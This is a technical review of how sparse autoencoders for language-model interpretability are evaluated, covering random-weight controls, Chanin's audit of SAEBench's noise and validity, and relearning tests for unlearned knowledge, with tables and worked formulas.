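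The table gives the three-seed averages for the BatchTopK design on layer 12 of Gemma. Explained variance measures reconstruction quality, and a perfect copy scores 1.

| Version | Explained variance | Sparse probing, one latent | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

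The 0.69 for sparse probing therefore belongs to the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for RAVEL to the soft-frozen one. Neither control did well on both tests. The soft-frozen decoder lost 0.06 on probing, and the frozen decoder lost 0.17 on RAVEL. The frozen decoder in the table has directions that follow the overall spread of the model's real activations, so it is not purely random. A frozen decoder with directions drawn evenly from all possibilities scored 0.669 on probing.

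The interpretability score of 0.88 given in the main text is for the soft-frozen decoder and comes from a single run on 200 latents per SAE. GPT-4o mini judged 100 passages per latent, half of which activated the latent, so guessing would give 0.5. The frozen encoder did much worse, with only about 30% of its latents scoring above 0.7. Some of those were still surprisingly readable, including one that responded to the names of sports teams.

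### Whether the controls really matched

The abstract describes the controls as matching trained SAEs, but significance tests in an appendix often favor the trained SAEs. The tests covered 30 comparisons per measure, across both models, all three layers and two SAE designs. The trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on sparse probing and in 20 on RAVEL. With only three seeds, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the controls match trained SAEs.

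The soft-frozen decoder was never significantly worse than the fully trained SAEs on RAVEL, but four of those six comparisons could hardly have shown a difference. An edit that changes nothing would score about 0 for Cause and 1 for Isolation, which average to 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, the fully trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, barely above that baseline, so the results from those layers provide very little evidence about random controls.

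Layer 12 is more informative because the trained SAE scored 0.22 above that floor. The frozen decoder kept only about a quarter of this margin and the frozen encoder about two thirds. RAVEL therefore distinguishes a trained SAE from one with random directions, but not from one whose directions can move within a limit.

### What the controls could still learn

Sparse probing uses only the latents' activations, which the encoder produces. An SAE with a frozen decoder is a poor control for sparse probing and automated interpretability because its encoder can still learn. An SAE with a frozen encoder is a much better control. It scored 0.638 on sparse probing, compared with 0.721 for the trained SAE and 0.5 for guessing.

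Even so, an SAE with random detectors reached more than half of the trained SAE's margin over guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the size of the dictionary: the test uses labelled examples to choose the best of 73,728 latents for each concept, and some random latents are bound to track the concept fairly well. This is a weakness in the test. SAEBench's baseline, which uses a single raw activation entry, had already scored 0.65 on the same model, so the range between a crude method and a good SAE was narrow.

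With five latents instead of one, the best control trailed the trained SAE by 3.0% to 7.9% of the trained score. Korznikov and colleagues used this result to answer the objection that SAEs might represent a concept with a group of latents. They found little sign that trained groups were much better than the controls.

The soft-frozen decoder needs a different explanation. A cosine similarity of 0.8 sounds close to the starting point, but it allows a latent's direction to turn by 37 degrees. Suppose a feature in the model is perpendicular to the latent's random start. The latent can still turn towards it until their cosine similarity is

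$$\sqrt{1 - 0.8^2} = 0.6$$

Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional activations typically have a similarity of about 0.02. The soft-frozen decoder can therefore learn directions far closer to a feature than chance would produce, and its encoder is unrestricted.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the probability that any latent can exactly reach a given feature's direction is below $10^{-315}$. But a latent that is only 0.6 aligned with "country" may still be enough to change a model's answer about which country Paris is in, especially since RAVEL uses labelled examples to choose which latents to swap.

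They also tried tighter limits. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, which allows a turn of only 18 degrees, RAVEL fell from 0.728 to 0.681. With evenly drawn directions held fixed, it was 0.562. Explained variance dropped from 0.691 to 0.430 between those last two settings. Most of the benefit on RAVEL thus came from small learned movements, which random directions alone could not replace. But on sparse probing, fixing the decoder completely made no clear difference.

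Ordinary SAEs may also depend on small movements from their random initialization. Korznikov and colleagues chose the limit of 0.8 after noticing that a JumpReLU SAE had reached an explained variance of 0.80 after 5% of training, while most latents were still close to where they started. Its final explained variance was 0.86. They call this "lazy training" and see it as a sign that SAEs score well without discovering new directions. But if most of the useful learning happens within that range, a control that permits it removes little of that learning.

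The near-tie on sparse probing is therefore mostly evidence that the test is weak, and the tie on RAVEL mostly that the control is capable. The interpretability scores probably reflect both a weak test and a capable control, since the soft-frozen decoder nearly matched the trained SAE while the frozen encoder did not.

The claims about these results have become more cautious. A summary posted with the first version of the paper described SAEs as "barely better than random baselines", and the abstract concluded that they do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. ICML's listed abstract for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concludes only that current metrics cannot establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The evidence supports this narrower claim much better. The latest version also recommends training all three controls alongside any new SAE design, using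 several seeds, and judging the gap on each measure separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.

Some tests separate the versions more clearly. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites an experiment by Makelov and colleagues on the Mary-and-John task, which MIB also uses. The experiment tested how well a few latents could control the part of the model that picks the right name. An SAE with a frozen decoder did markedly worse than trained ones. This fits the drop from 0.720 to 0.554 on RAVEL, since both tests put edited latents back into the model and so depend on the decoder's directions.

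### A test with 3,200 known features

No one has a list of the true features in Gemma, so none of these comparisons can show directly whether an SAE found them. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and treated each as a feature. Each artificial activation was a sum of about 20 of these features, with varying strengths. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones, which matched the data. A feature counted as recovered if some latent had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

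In the simpler version, all features were equally common. BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs both reached an explained variance of 0.67, but each recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features. In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. Explained variance rose to 0.71, and BatchTopK recovered 297 features (9%) and JumpReLU 225 (7%), almost all of them among the most common.

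This is direct evidence that good reconstruction does not require the right features, because many wrong sets of directions can add up to roughly the right activation.

However, the result does not hold for TopK. The other three designs recovered 7 to 9% of the features, but TopK recovered far more, which shows that the data contained enough information to do so. TopK also came closest to the true features on SynthSAEBench, a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features. TopK keeps the same number of latents active for every token, whereas BatchTopK, a similar design, fixes only the average over a batch.

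The artificial data is probably harder than Gemma's activations in at least one respect, because its features interfere with each other more. Both setups have 32 latents per dimension, but two random directions in 100 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.1, five times the value for Gemma. But the artificial features occur independently, unlike real ones. Korznikov and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt that adding correlations would help SAEs that already fail without them. Because of these differences, the 9% figure does not estimate what share of Gemma's features an SAE finds.

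When they compared TopK SAEs with frozen versions on Gemma, the frozen controls were about as competitive as they were for the other designs. They conclude that TopK's advantage is an artefact of the artificial data. But the same result would appear if TopK did find more of Gemma's features and the tests were too insensitive to detect the difference. They themselves argue that the tests are weak, so this explanation is hard to dismiss.

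### SAEs on a model that has learned nothing

An earlier study randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies of these models with the weights replaced by random numbers of a similar size, and on copies from before the first training step. A random model cannot predict text and has no learned features for an SAE to find.

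A language model described 100 latents from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked words in a text activated the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In a further control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word, so a repeated word had a different input each time. Scores in this control were near chance.

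The noise control helps explain the result. A random network still turns the same word into similar activations each time, and an SAE can detect this similarity. A latent that activates only on the word "cat" is easy to describe, and the description predicts its activations very well. The high score therefore correctly measures readability, but it isn't evidence that the model has learned a concept.

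Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activation was spread over different words. In the trained models, the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if latents there represent more abstract concepts. In the random models, it tended to be lower and did not increase with depth. This simple word count thus distinguished trained from random models where the interpretability score could not, although a latent can respond to many words without representing anything abstract.

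Scores for trained and random models did not always overlap. The random versions of the smallest models scored relatively low, and Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer transformers. A 2024 study of chess models also found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because many words are rare and already carry a specific meaning, so the input contains much of the structure that an SAE is meant to find. Useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, are not necessarily rare in the same way.

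The problem may extend beyond interpretability scores. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that SAEs trained on a random transformer have scored higher on SAEBench's TPP measure than SAEs trained on a real one. Loss recovered is not useful for this comparison because a random model predicts text so badly that there is no performance to recover.

### Similar scores from different latents

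Even when an SAE has learned from a trained model, its scores may not depend on which particular latents it has. In October 2026, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues tested this in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* by cutting the training data. They trained four SAE designs on three language models with 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, then compared each SAE with one trained on 500 million.

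On SAEBench, even SAEs trained on a hundredth of the data scored close to the fully trained SAE on reconstruction, sparse probing and TPP. More data did not consistently improve scores for RAVEL, spurious correlation removal, automated interpretability or unlearning. These scores went up in some cases and down in others, and unlearning varied most. Absorption was often lower in SAEs trained on less data.

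Ghosh and colleagues then checked whether the SAEs had learned the same latents. They paired each latent in the SAE trained on less data with one in the SAE trained on 500 million tokens, once by comparing encoder directions and once by comparing decoder directions. A latent counted as a strict match if both methods chose the same partner and both cosine similarities were above 0.7. The table gives the share of latents that were strict matches on Gemma-2-2B.

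| Training tokens | BatchTopK | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

For BatchTopK at 5 million tokens, the two methods agreed on a partner for 67% of latents, but most of these pairs were only loosely similar. In one such pair from a ReLU SAE, the latent from the smaller-data version responded to medical topics such as cancer, while its partner responded to mathematical expressions and code. In a closely aligned pair, both latents responded to comparative adjectives. Agreement between the methods is therefore weak evidence that two latents represent the same thing.

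*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* also found this order of events during training. The reconstruction error of SAEs on a small arithmetic model stopped improving by epoch 20 (the twentieth pass through the data), while their latents kept becoming more reproducible for over 1,000 epochs. The average similarity eventually reached 0.73, 2.44 times the value for random dictionaries. Random dictionaries would therefore score about 0.30 on this model, so a measure of reproducibility needs a random control too.

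The strict-match figures for Gemma would also be easier to interpret with an upper reference point, such as the match rate between two SAEs both trained on 500 million tokens. Ghosh and colleagues cite Paulo and Belrose, who found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learn substantially different latents. That match rate might therefore be well below 100%, and some of the mismatch at 50 million tokens may come from the random starts rather than the amount of data.

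A shared starting point could bias the figures in the other direction. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues print, the matched latents have the same index number in both SAEs (1507, for example). With many thousands of latents, this is very unlikely unless both SAEs began from the same random values. If they did, some of the agreement may come from those initial values, and SAEs with independent starts could match even less.

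Latents that match poorly between runs may not be noise. Ghosh and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that latents that change between runs tend to lie in groups whose combined directions do reappear. Two SAEs could then capture the same information but divide it differently, which would explain why the benchmark scores stay similar. Treating latent 1507 as a concept the model uses would still be a problem, because another training run might divide that concept among several latents.

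## An audit of SAEBench's noise, ranking power and validity

The random controls exposed weaknesses in a few of SAEBench's measures. In May 2026, David Chanin published a broader audit, *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, and advised researchers to stop using two of the measures, spurious correlation removal (SCR) and targeted probe perturbation (TPP). Chanin co-authored SAEBench and helped build its absorption measure. In February, he and Garriga-Alonso had already complained in *SynthSAEBench* (2026) that SAEBench's scores were too noisy to separate similar designs.

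The audit starts from five properties that a good measure should have:

- The score goes up with the true quality of the SAE, wherever someone knows the true quality.
- The score rises as an SAE trains.
- The same SAE gets nearly the same score whatever random seed the evaluation uses.
- The differences between SAEs are much larger than the score's random fluctuations.
- The ranking stays the same when the experimenter changes a setting that shouldn't matter, such as how many latents to delete.

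No single set of SAEs could test all five, so Chanin ran three tests. He scored the same SAE repeatedly, tracked scores through training, and compared scores with the right answer on artificial data. He covered SCR, TPP, RAVEL, automated interpretability, and two versions of sparse probing, the original and the later sae-probes, which has 113 datasets.

Chanin also checked his set-up against SAEBench's published results for one Gemma Scope SAE. His averages were within about 0.012 of the published ones, except for SCR with 500 deleted latents, where his was 0.042 lower. A faulty installation is therefore unlikely to explain his findings.

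### The same SAE scored five times

Karvonen and colleagues had required every measure to be deterministic, and a fixed random seed is enough to make a program return the same score each time. But the choice of seed is arbitrary, and it determines details such as which latents the interpretability test samples.

Chanin measured how much this matters by running each evaluation with five different seeds on one public Gemma Scope SAE, which has 65,000 latents and was trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The SAE stayed the same, so any spread in the scores was noise.

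This spread gives the smallest difference between two SAEs that a researcher should trust. Suppose the researcher scores each SAE once, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of a single score. Both scores contain an error, so the difference $\Delta$ between them has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\Delta) = \sigma^2 + \sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2$$

If the researcher knew $\sigma$ exactly, two equally good SAEs would differ by less than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\sigma$ in 95% of comparisons. Chanin had only an estimate $s$ from five runs. He therefore replaced 1.96 with 2.776, the corresponding value from the t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, which allows for the uncertainty in $s$:

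$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

TPP with 50 deleted latents had a mean of 0.094 and a standard deviation of 0.021, so the smallest reliable difference between two scores is $3.93 \times 0.021 \approx 0.083$. Two SAEs that scored 0.06 and 0.13 would differ by less than this, so they could easily be equally good even though one score is more than twice the other.

The table gives the same calculation for other measures.

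| Measure | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| RAVEL, combined score | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| SCR, 20 latents deleted | 0.263 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
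| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| TPP, 20 latents deleted | 0.045 | 0.016 | 0.063 |
| TPP, 50 latents deleted | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

At SAEBench's main setting of 20 deleted latents, the smallest difference in TPP scores that can be reliably detected is larger than the TPP score itself. SCR scores are much less noisy.

RAVEL's combined score also varies much less than the two scores it averages. Cause and Isolation each had a standard deviation of nearly 0.02. If their errors were independent, the combined score would have a standard deviation of about 0.013, but it was 0.001. The errors must therefore almost cancel, so a run that changes the target attribute more often also damages the other attributes more often. This is a good reason to report only the combined score.

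A researcher can reduce the noise by averaging several runs per SAE. With $S$ runs each, Chanin's formula becomes

$$|\Delta|^*_S = t_{0.025,\,2S-2}\; s\,\sqrt{2/S}$$

which gives about $2.3s$ for three runs and $1.5s$ for five. (The paper prints $1.6s$ and $1.0s$, which don't follow from its own formula.) Five runs per SAE would lower the threshold for TPP with 50 latents from 0.083 to about 0.031.

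These thresholds don't transfer well to other SAEs. Chanin repeated the test on a smaller Gemma SAE and on SAEs for GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.1-8B. He says the standard deviations vary by up to about a factor of two, but his tables show larger differences. For TPP with 50 latents, the standard deviation was 0.021 and 0.025 on the two Gemma SAEs but only 0.006 on GPT-2 Small and 0.003 on Llama. Much of the evidence that TPP is noisy therefore comes from the Gemma SAEs. The thresholds also cover only the noise in the evaluation, and retraining the same design from a different random start would add more.

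### Telling similar SAEs apart

Researchers use SAEBench mostly to choose between designs, so Chanin next tested whether its measures can rank them. He first trained four SAEs that differed a lot: a BatchTopK and a Matryoshka SAE with 50 active latents, and one of each with 100. He trained each on 1.5 billion tokens and scored 28 checkpoints along the way.

For each measure, he divided the spread between the four SAEs by the random movement from one checkpoint to the next. Reconstruction error had the highest ratio, at 14.2. The next highest was sae-probes at 5.4 to 6.6, followed by ordinary sparse probing with one latent at 4.2. SCR with up to 20 deleted latents reached 3.5 to 3.9, compared with 2.6 for RAVEL's combined score and 1.8 for automated interpretability.

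Most design choices are smaller than this, so Chanin also trained four close variants of one Matryoshka SAE. They differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes, from one to four, the training procedure drew at random at each step. He trained every variant from three random seeds and scored nine later checkpoints of each run, which gave 108 scores per measure. He then split the variance of those scores into three parts and calculated how much came from the choice of variant:

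$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{variant}}}{V_{\text{variant}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

In a simulation with pure noise, this share exceeded 0.20 less than once in a thousand trials. On the real SAEs, only seven of the 34 measures exceeded 0.20. The total is 34 because Chanin counts each setting, such as SCR with 10 or 20 latents, as a separate measure. Four of the seven were basic statistics: reconstruction error, explained variance, cosine similarity and the fraction of latents that ever activate. The others were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and RAVEL's combined score.

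RAVEL's place among the seven is uncertain because the training seed accounted for 26% of its variance and the variant for 25%, and the variants ranked in rather different orders across the three seeds. For sparse probing with one latent, SAEBench's usual setting, the training seed accounted for 71% of the variance and the variant for 5%.

On nine measures, including SCR with 10 latents and TPP with 10 or 20, each of the three seeds produced a different winner. This adds little to the case against these measures, because about 13 of the 34 measures would show the same pattern if the winners were purely random.

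The low shares could mean that the measures are too noisy, or that the four variants are about equally good. Chanin treats them as a weakness of the measures, but nobody knows the true quality of these SAEs. Reconstruction error ranked the variants consistently, but that doesn't show that they differ in quality, because better reconstruction doesn't always make a better SAE, which is why SAEBench exists. Either way, on most of these measures, someone who trained each variant once and picked the one with the highest score would be choosing largely by chance.

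The measures also ranked the SAEs differently. Chanin compared the rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The correlation averaged 0.44 for the four very different SAEs but only 0.08 for the Matryoshka variants.

### Scores that fell as training went on

Karvonen and colleagues had scored a few checkpoints of TopK and ReLU SAEs and reported that many measures improved slowly after the first 50 million tokens, but in Chanin's longer runs, SCR and TPP worsened at many settings. The table gives the change in score per billion training tokens for three of his four SAEs.

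| Measure and SAE | 10 latents deleted | 20 | 50 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR, BatchTopK, 50 active | −0.065 | −0.065 | −0.077 | −0.038 |
| SCR, BatchTopK, 100 active | −0.033 | −0.070 | −0.066 | −0.060 |
| SCR, Matryoshka, 50 active | +0.005 | +0.008 | −0.025 | −0.066 |
| TPP, BatchTopK, 50 active | +0.010 | −0.017 | −0.048 | −0.030 |
| TPP, BatchTopK, 100 active | +0.028 | +0.014 | −0.029 | −0.062 |
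| TPP, Matryoshka, 50 active | +0.025 | +0.002 | −0.021 | −0.026 |

With 50 or more deleted latents, TPP fell for all four SAEs as training continued. Chanin concludes that such scores make an untrained SAE look better than a trained one. This slightly overstates the result, because he measured the slopes only after the first 100 million tokens and so compared partly trained SAEs with fully trained ones. In a separate experiment, he scored an SAE with random weights and about as many active latents as a real one. With 10 deleted latents, the random SAE scored about zero on SCR and the real one scored 0.21.

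Part of the fall in SCR may reflect a real change in the SAEs rather than a fault in the metric. In the previous section's comparison of training budgets, SAEs trained on less data often had less absorption. If a standard SAE spreads a concept such as gender over more latents as it trains, deleting 10 or 20 latents removes less of the concept, and SCR should fall. The Matryoshka SAE in the table, which is designed to resist absorption, held steady at those two settings. But its scores also fell when 50 or more latents were deleted, which this explanation doesn't account for well.

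### An artificial model with 16,384 known features

A metric that has little noise and ranks SAEs clearly could still measure the wrong thing. Checking this requires SAEs whose true quality is known, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had built SynthSAEBench to supply them.

SynthSAEBench builds each activation by adding up known feature directions at random strengths, as Korznikov and colleagues did for their artificial data. It has 16,384 features, each a direction $d_i$ in a 768-dimensional space.

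An average activation contains 34 features. Some features are common and others very rare, and 10,880 features are organized into 128 trees. A child feature can appear only if its parent does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog" and "dog" implies "animal". Two children of the same parent never appear together. Weak correlations also link features that aren't related through a tree.

An SAE sees only the finished activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend giving it 4,096 latents, fewer than the number of features, because they assume that SAEs for real language models are also too small to hold everything. They then score its directions by pairing latents with true features, one to one, in the way that gives the best overall alignment. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) is the average cosine similarity of those pairs:

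$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{1}{\min(L, N)} \sum_{(i,j)} |w_j \cdot d_i|$$

Here $w_j$ is the direction of latent $j$, $L$ is the number of latents, and $N$ is the number of features. A second score, F1, measures whether each latent is active at the right times.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested five designs, which did not include plain TopK. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best, although they reconstructed the activations poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their latents one at a time, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. Packing the same features into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, further improved these SAEs' reconstruction and worsened their recovery. The SAEs had apparently learned to exploit the overlap.

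The best SAE design reached an F1 of about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained with labels on the more common features. SAEs therefore trail probes even when every feature is a single direction, which is the condition SAEs were designed for.

### Testing the measures against the right answer

Chanin used 35 SAEs trained on this artificial data, covering the five designs at seven sparsity levels. He added an oracle, an SAE whose latents are exactly the 4,096 most common features and always have the right values. Then he built artificial versions of three tests. For example, a sparse probing task might be to tell whether feature 1,347 is present, or whether features 17 and 1,098 are both present. RAVEL and automated interpretability need real language, so he could not test them this way.

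The table shows how well each measure's ranking of the 35 trained SAEs matched their ranking by MCC. The first numbers in each row are the settings he used.

| Measure | Settings (latents) | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, single features | 1, 4, 16 | +0.70, +0.76, +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations of a common and a rare feature | 1, 4, 16 | +0.55, +0.65, +0.82 |
| TPP, common features | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, +0.46, +0.60 |
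| TPP, rare features | 10, 100, 500 | +0.42, +0.75, +0.71 |
| SCR, common features | 10, 100, 500 | +0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |

Sparse probing did reasonably well, but its scores bunch together near the top. With 16 latents, almost every SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on single common features, while MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

The rare features in the TPP rows are a negative control. An SAE with 4,096 latents probably has none for these features, so a good measure should barely track quality on them. TPP tracked quality better on them than on the common features, which suggests that it responds to how an SAE mixes features.

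SCR with 10 deleted latents ranked the perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, probably because the number of deletions is fixed. The unwanted cue in these tasks was one or two features, and the oracle stores each feature in a single latent. Deleting ten latents therefore removes the cue and eight or nine other features, which may carry information the classifier needs. An SAE that spreads the cue over ten latents could lose less of that information. This would also explain why the correlation drops to −0.64 with 500 deletions, since the better an SAE isolates its concepts, the more unrelated concepts it loses.

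This is a flaw in SCR, which should reward clean isolation. But the artificial task probably exaggerates the problem. A concept such as gender in a biography involves names, pronouns and titles, so even an excellent SAE might need ten or twenty latents to represent it.

### How strong the case against SCR and TPP is

The correlation of −0.64 applies to a setting that Karvonen and colleagues had already set aside. They reported that designs kept their relative positions with 5 to 50 deletions but not with 500. On the artificial data, SCR's correlation with MCC was positive with up to 20 deletions but was −0.31 with 50. Their choice of 20 was therefore below the point where the correlation turned negative, but not far below it.

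Chanin also repeated the test on three variations of the artificial model, in which features appeared more often, less often, or with more variable strength. With 10 deletions, SCR's correlation with MCC ranged from +0.90 to −0.10. He considers this range too wide to be chance, but each figure comes from only five trained SAEs and one set of tasks, and a correlation of −0.10 across five SAEs is indistinguishable from zero. When he included the oracle and some deliberately damaged SAEs, TPP did better on all three variations than on the main model.

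TPP has the weaker record overall. With 20 deletions on Gemma, a single run is nearly useless for comparing SAEs. More deletions give larger scores, but these scores fall during training. SAEs trained on a random language model also scored highly on TPP, which is another reason for doubt. Karvonen and colleagues argued that comparing these scores with those from a real model was misleading, because probes on the random model start at much lower accuracy. Their defence is fair, but it doesn't apply to the audit, which compared SAEs for the same model.

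The evidence on SCR is more mixed. With 10 or 20 deletions, it is fairly steady, separates very different SAEs, and correlated positively with the truth on the main artificial model. It probably carries some information at those settings, especially if a researcher averages several runs. Chanin's advice to drop it is sensible mainly because its results depend heavily on the number of deletions, and no one knows the right number for a real concept. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026), which appeared after the audit, still scores SAEs with both measures, deleting between 2 and 100 latents.

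### What survives

Of the measures Chanin audited, sae-probes performed best. It had very little noise, separated the four different SAEs more clearly than any measure except the reconstruction statistics, and detected differences between the Matryoshka variants at two of its settings. He attributes this to its larger number of datasets and its cross-validation. He also recommends reporting reconstruction, ordinary sparse probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL's combined score.

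But sae-probes tests only an SAE's encoder. Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope SAE, so that every latent activated at the usual times but added the wrong direction to the reconstruction. The SAE's score on sae-probes was 0.881 before and after. Its scores on sparse probing and automated interpretability hardly changed either, as the frozen-decoder controls would suggest. Its RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29 and its SCR score from 0.21 to zero. Its TPP score fell from 0.046 to 0.004, but this drop is less certain because TPP was so noisy. A researcher who follows the advice to drop SCR and TPP therefore needs RAVEL alongside sae-probes to detect a bad decoder. SAEBench's version of RAVEL works only with Gemma models, so researchers using other models need another way to test the decoder.

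The evidence that sae-probes tracks true quality is also indirect. It comes from the artificial version of sparse probing, because the artificial model has no counterpart to the 113 real datasets.

Chanin did not audit the unlearning measure, which needs a chat model while the other tests use base models. He also left out absorption, arguing that it diagnoses one specific fault and does not score general quality. That distinction is reasonable, but it left the measure he helped to build unaudited. The tests of ranking and training all used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, so measures that failed there might work better on other models.

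The artificial data is the other main source of uncertainty. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that they don't know how many features a real model has, how strongly the features correlate or how deep their hierarchies go, and that some real concepts may not be single directions. They argue that an SAE design that fails under such favourable conditions is very unlikely to work on a real model. This argument is less convincing for a measure such as SCR, which was built for broad concepts such as gender and sentiment and might work better on those than on one or two artificial features.

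### What this means for SAEBench's original rankings

SCR and TPP were two of the five measures on which Matryoshka SAEs did best. Karvonen and colleagues had named SCR and absorption among the measures that separated designs most clearly.

Noise alone is unlikely to explain the Matryoshka lead on SCR. The lead was 30–40% on a score of about 0.26, or around 0.08 to 0.10, which is well above the smallest reliable difference of 0.031, and it appeared at several levels of sparsity. It is harder to interpret because its size probably depends on how long the SAEs trained. In the audit's figures for 20 deletions, BatchTopK SAEs lost about 0.07 per billion training tokens while a Matryoshka SAE stayed level. The TPP result is best ignored. On sparse probing, Matryoshka's lead was so narrow that a different seed could have reversed it.

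That leaves absorption and RAVEL. Nobody has audited absorption, but the gap there was very large. RAVEL has little evaluation noise, though its training noise may be larger. The claim that Matryoshka SAEs improve as they get wider has lost more support, because it rested mainly on SCR. The absorption results still support the claim that standard SAEs get worse with width.

SynthSAEBench adds some support from outside the suite, since Matryoshka SAEs also recovered more of the true features there than the other architectures tested. However, two thirds of its features belong to hierarchies, which the Matryoshka loss was designed to handle. Matryoshka SAEs usually stayed ahead when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso varied many other properties of the data, but all the variations they describe kept the hierarchies.

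The original ranking of the other six designs is much less certain. BatchTopK and JumpReLU scored almost the same on the artificial data, and most of SAEBench's measures can't detect differences that small in a single run. A gap of a few hundredths in sparse probing or TPP was therefore not a good reason to choose one of these two over the other.

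## Relearning tests: whether unlearned knowledge can be brought back

In a relearning test, the tester fine-tunes the unlearned model on a limited amount of data and measures how much of the removed knowledge returns. SAEBench's unlearning measure does not include such a test. Łucki and colleagues ran a small one with ten unrelated passages, and other groups have run larger and better controlled ones.

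### The protocol

Suppose an experimenter invents 1,000 people, gives each a random year of birth and trains a model on them. Every test question offers four years, so guessing gives 25%. The experimenter makes the model unlearn all 1,000 people, then splits them at random into 800 for fine-tuning and 200 for scoring. The model answers questions about those 200 people three times:

- before unlearning, it gets 70% right;
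- after unlearning, it gets 30% right;
- after fine-tuning on the other 800 people, it gets 65% right.

The recovery score is 35 percentage points. As a share of what unlearning took away, it is

$$\frac{65 - 30}{70 - 30} = 0.875$$

so 87.5% of the loss has come back.

The model can't have worked out the other 200 birth years from the 800 in the new data, because the two sets are unrelated. Fine-tuning can still help because unlearning may have trained the model to behave in a general way, such as avoiding the right answer to any question about a birthday. Fine-tuning on some of the people would then undo that behavior for all of them.

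This reasoning fails if the data leaks, for example because some people appear in both groups or the right option is usually the second one. To check, the experimenter runs the same fine-tuning on a model that never saw any of the 1,000 people. If this control stays at about 25%, the rise to 65% must come from knowledge left in the weights. If it reaches 55%, leaks could explain most of the rise.

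Papers report recovery in different units. Deeb and Roger divide the unlearned model's accuracy after fine-tuning by the original model's accuracy after the same fine-tuning. Suppose unlearning lowers a model's accuracy from 70% to 30%, and fine-tuning then raises it to 65%. If the original model stays at 70% after the same fine-tuning, their recovery rate is 65/70, or 93%. A model that recovered nothing would still get 30/70, or 43%, so their percentages can't be compared directly with the share of lost accuracy recovered.

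### Text that leaves out the answer

In June 2024, Hu and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning on loosely related text could bring unlearned knowledge back. Some earlier relearning tests had used fine-tuning data that contained answers to the evaluation questions, so Hu and colleagues excluded those answers from their data.

In one experiment, Hu and colleagues tested Phi-1.5, a small language model, on ten of TOFU's invented authors. They unlearned the forget set with gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training so that the model gets worse at that data. For each author, they chose one book title, removed every question that mentioned it from the fine-tuning data, and checked whether the fine-tuned model would produce it anyway. Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, for example, wrote "Promise by the Seine" and "Le Petit Sultan". When asked for the second title, the unlearned model answered "Tensor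 Law". After fine-tuning on questions that mentioned only the first book, it answered "Le Petit Sultan".

They did the same with Harry Potter, after removing every sentence containing "Hermione" or "Granger" from the fine-tuning text. The unlearned model had called the character who campaigns for house-elves "Emily", but after fine-tuning it named Hermione Granger. They also checked that the fine-tuning text alone was not enough to infer the missing names.

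In both experiments, the missing name came back more than 70% of the time if unlearning had stopped early, and less often if it had run longer. On TOFU, the success rate also fell when fine-tuning went beyond 40 steps.

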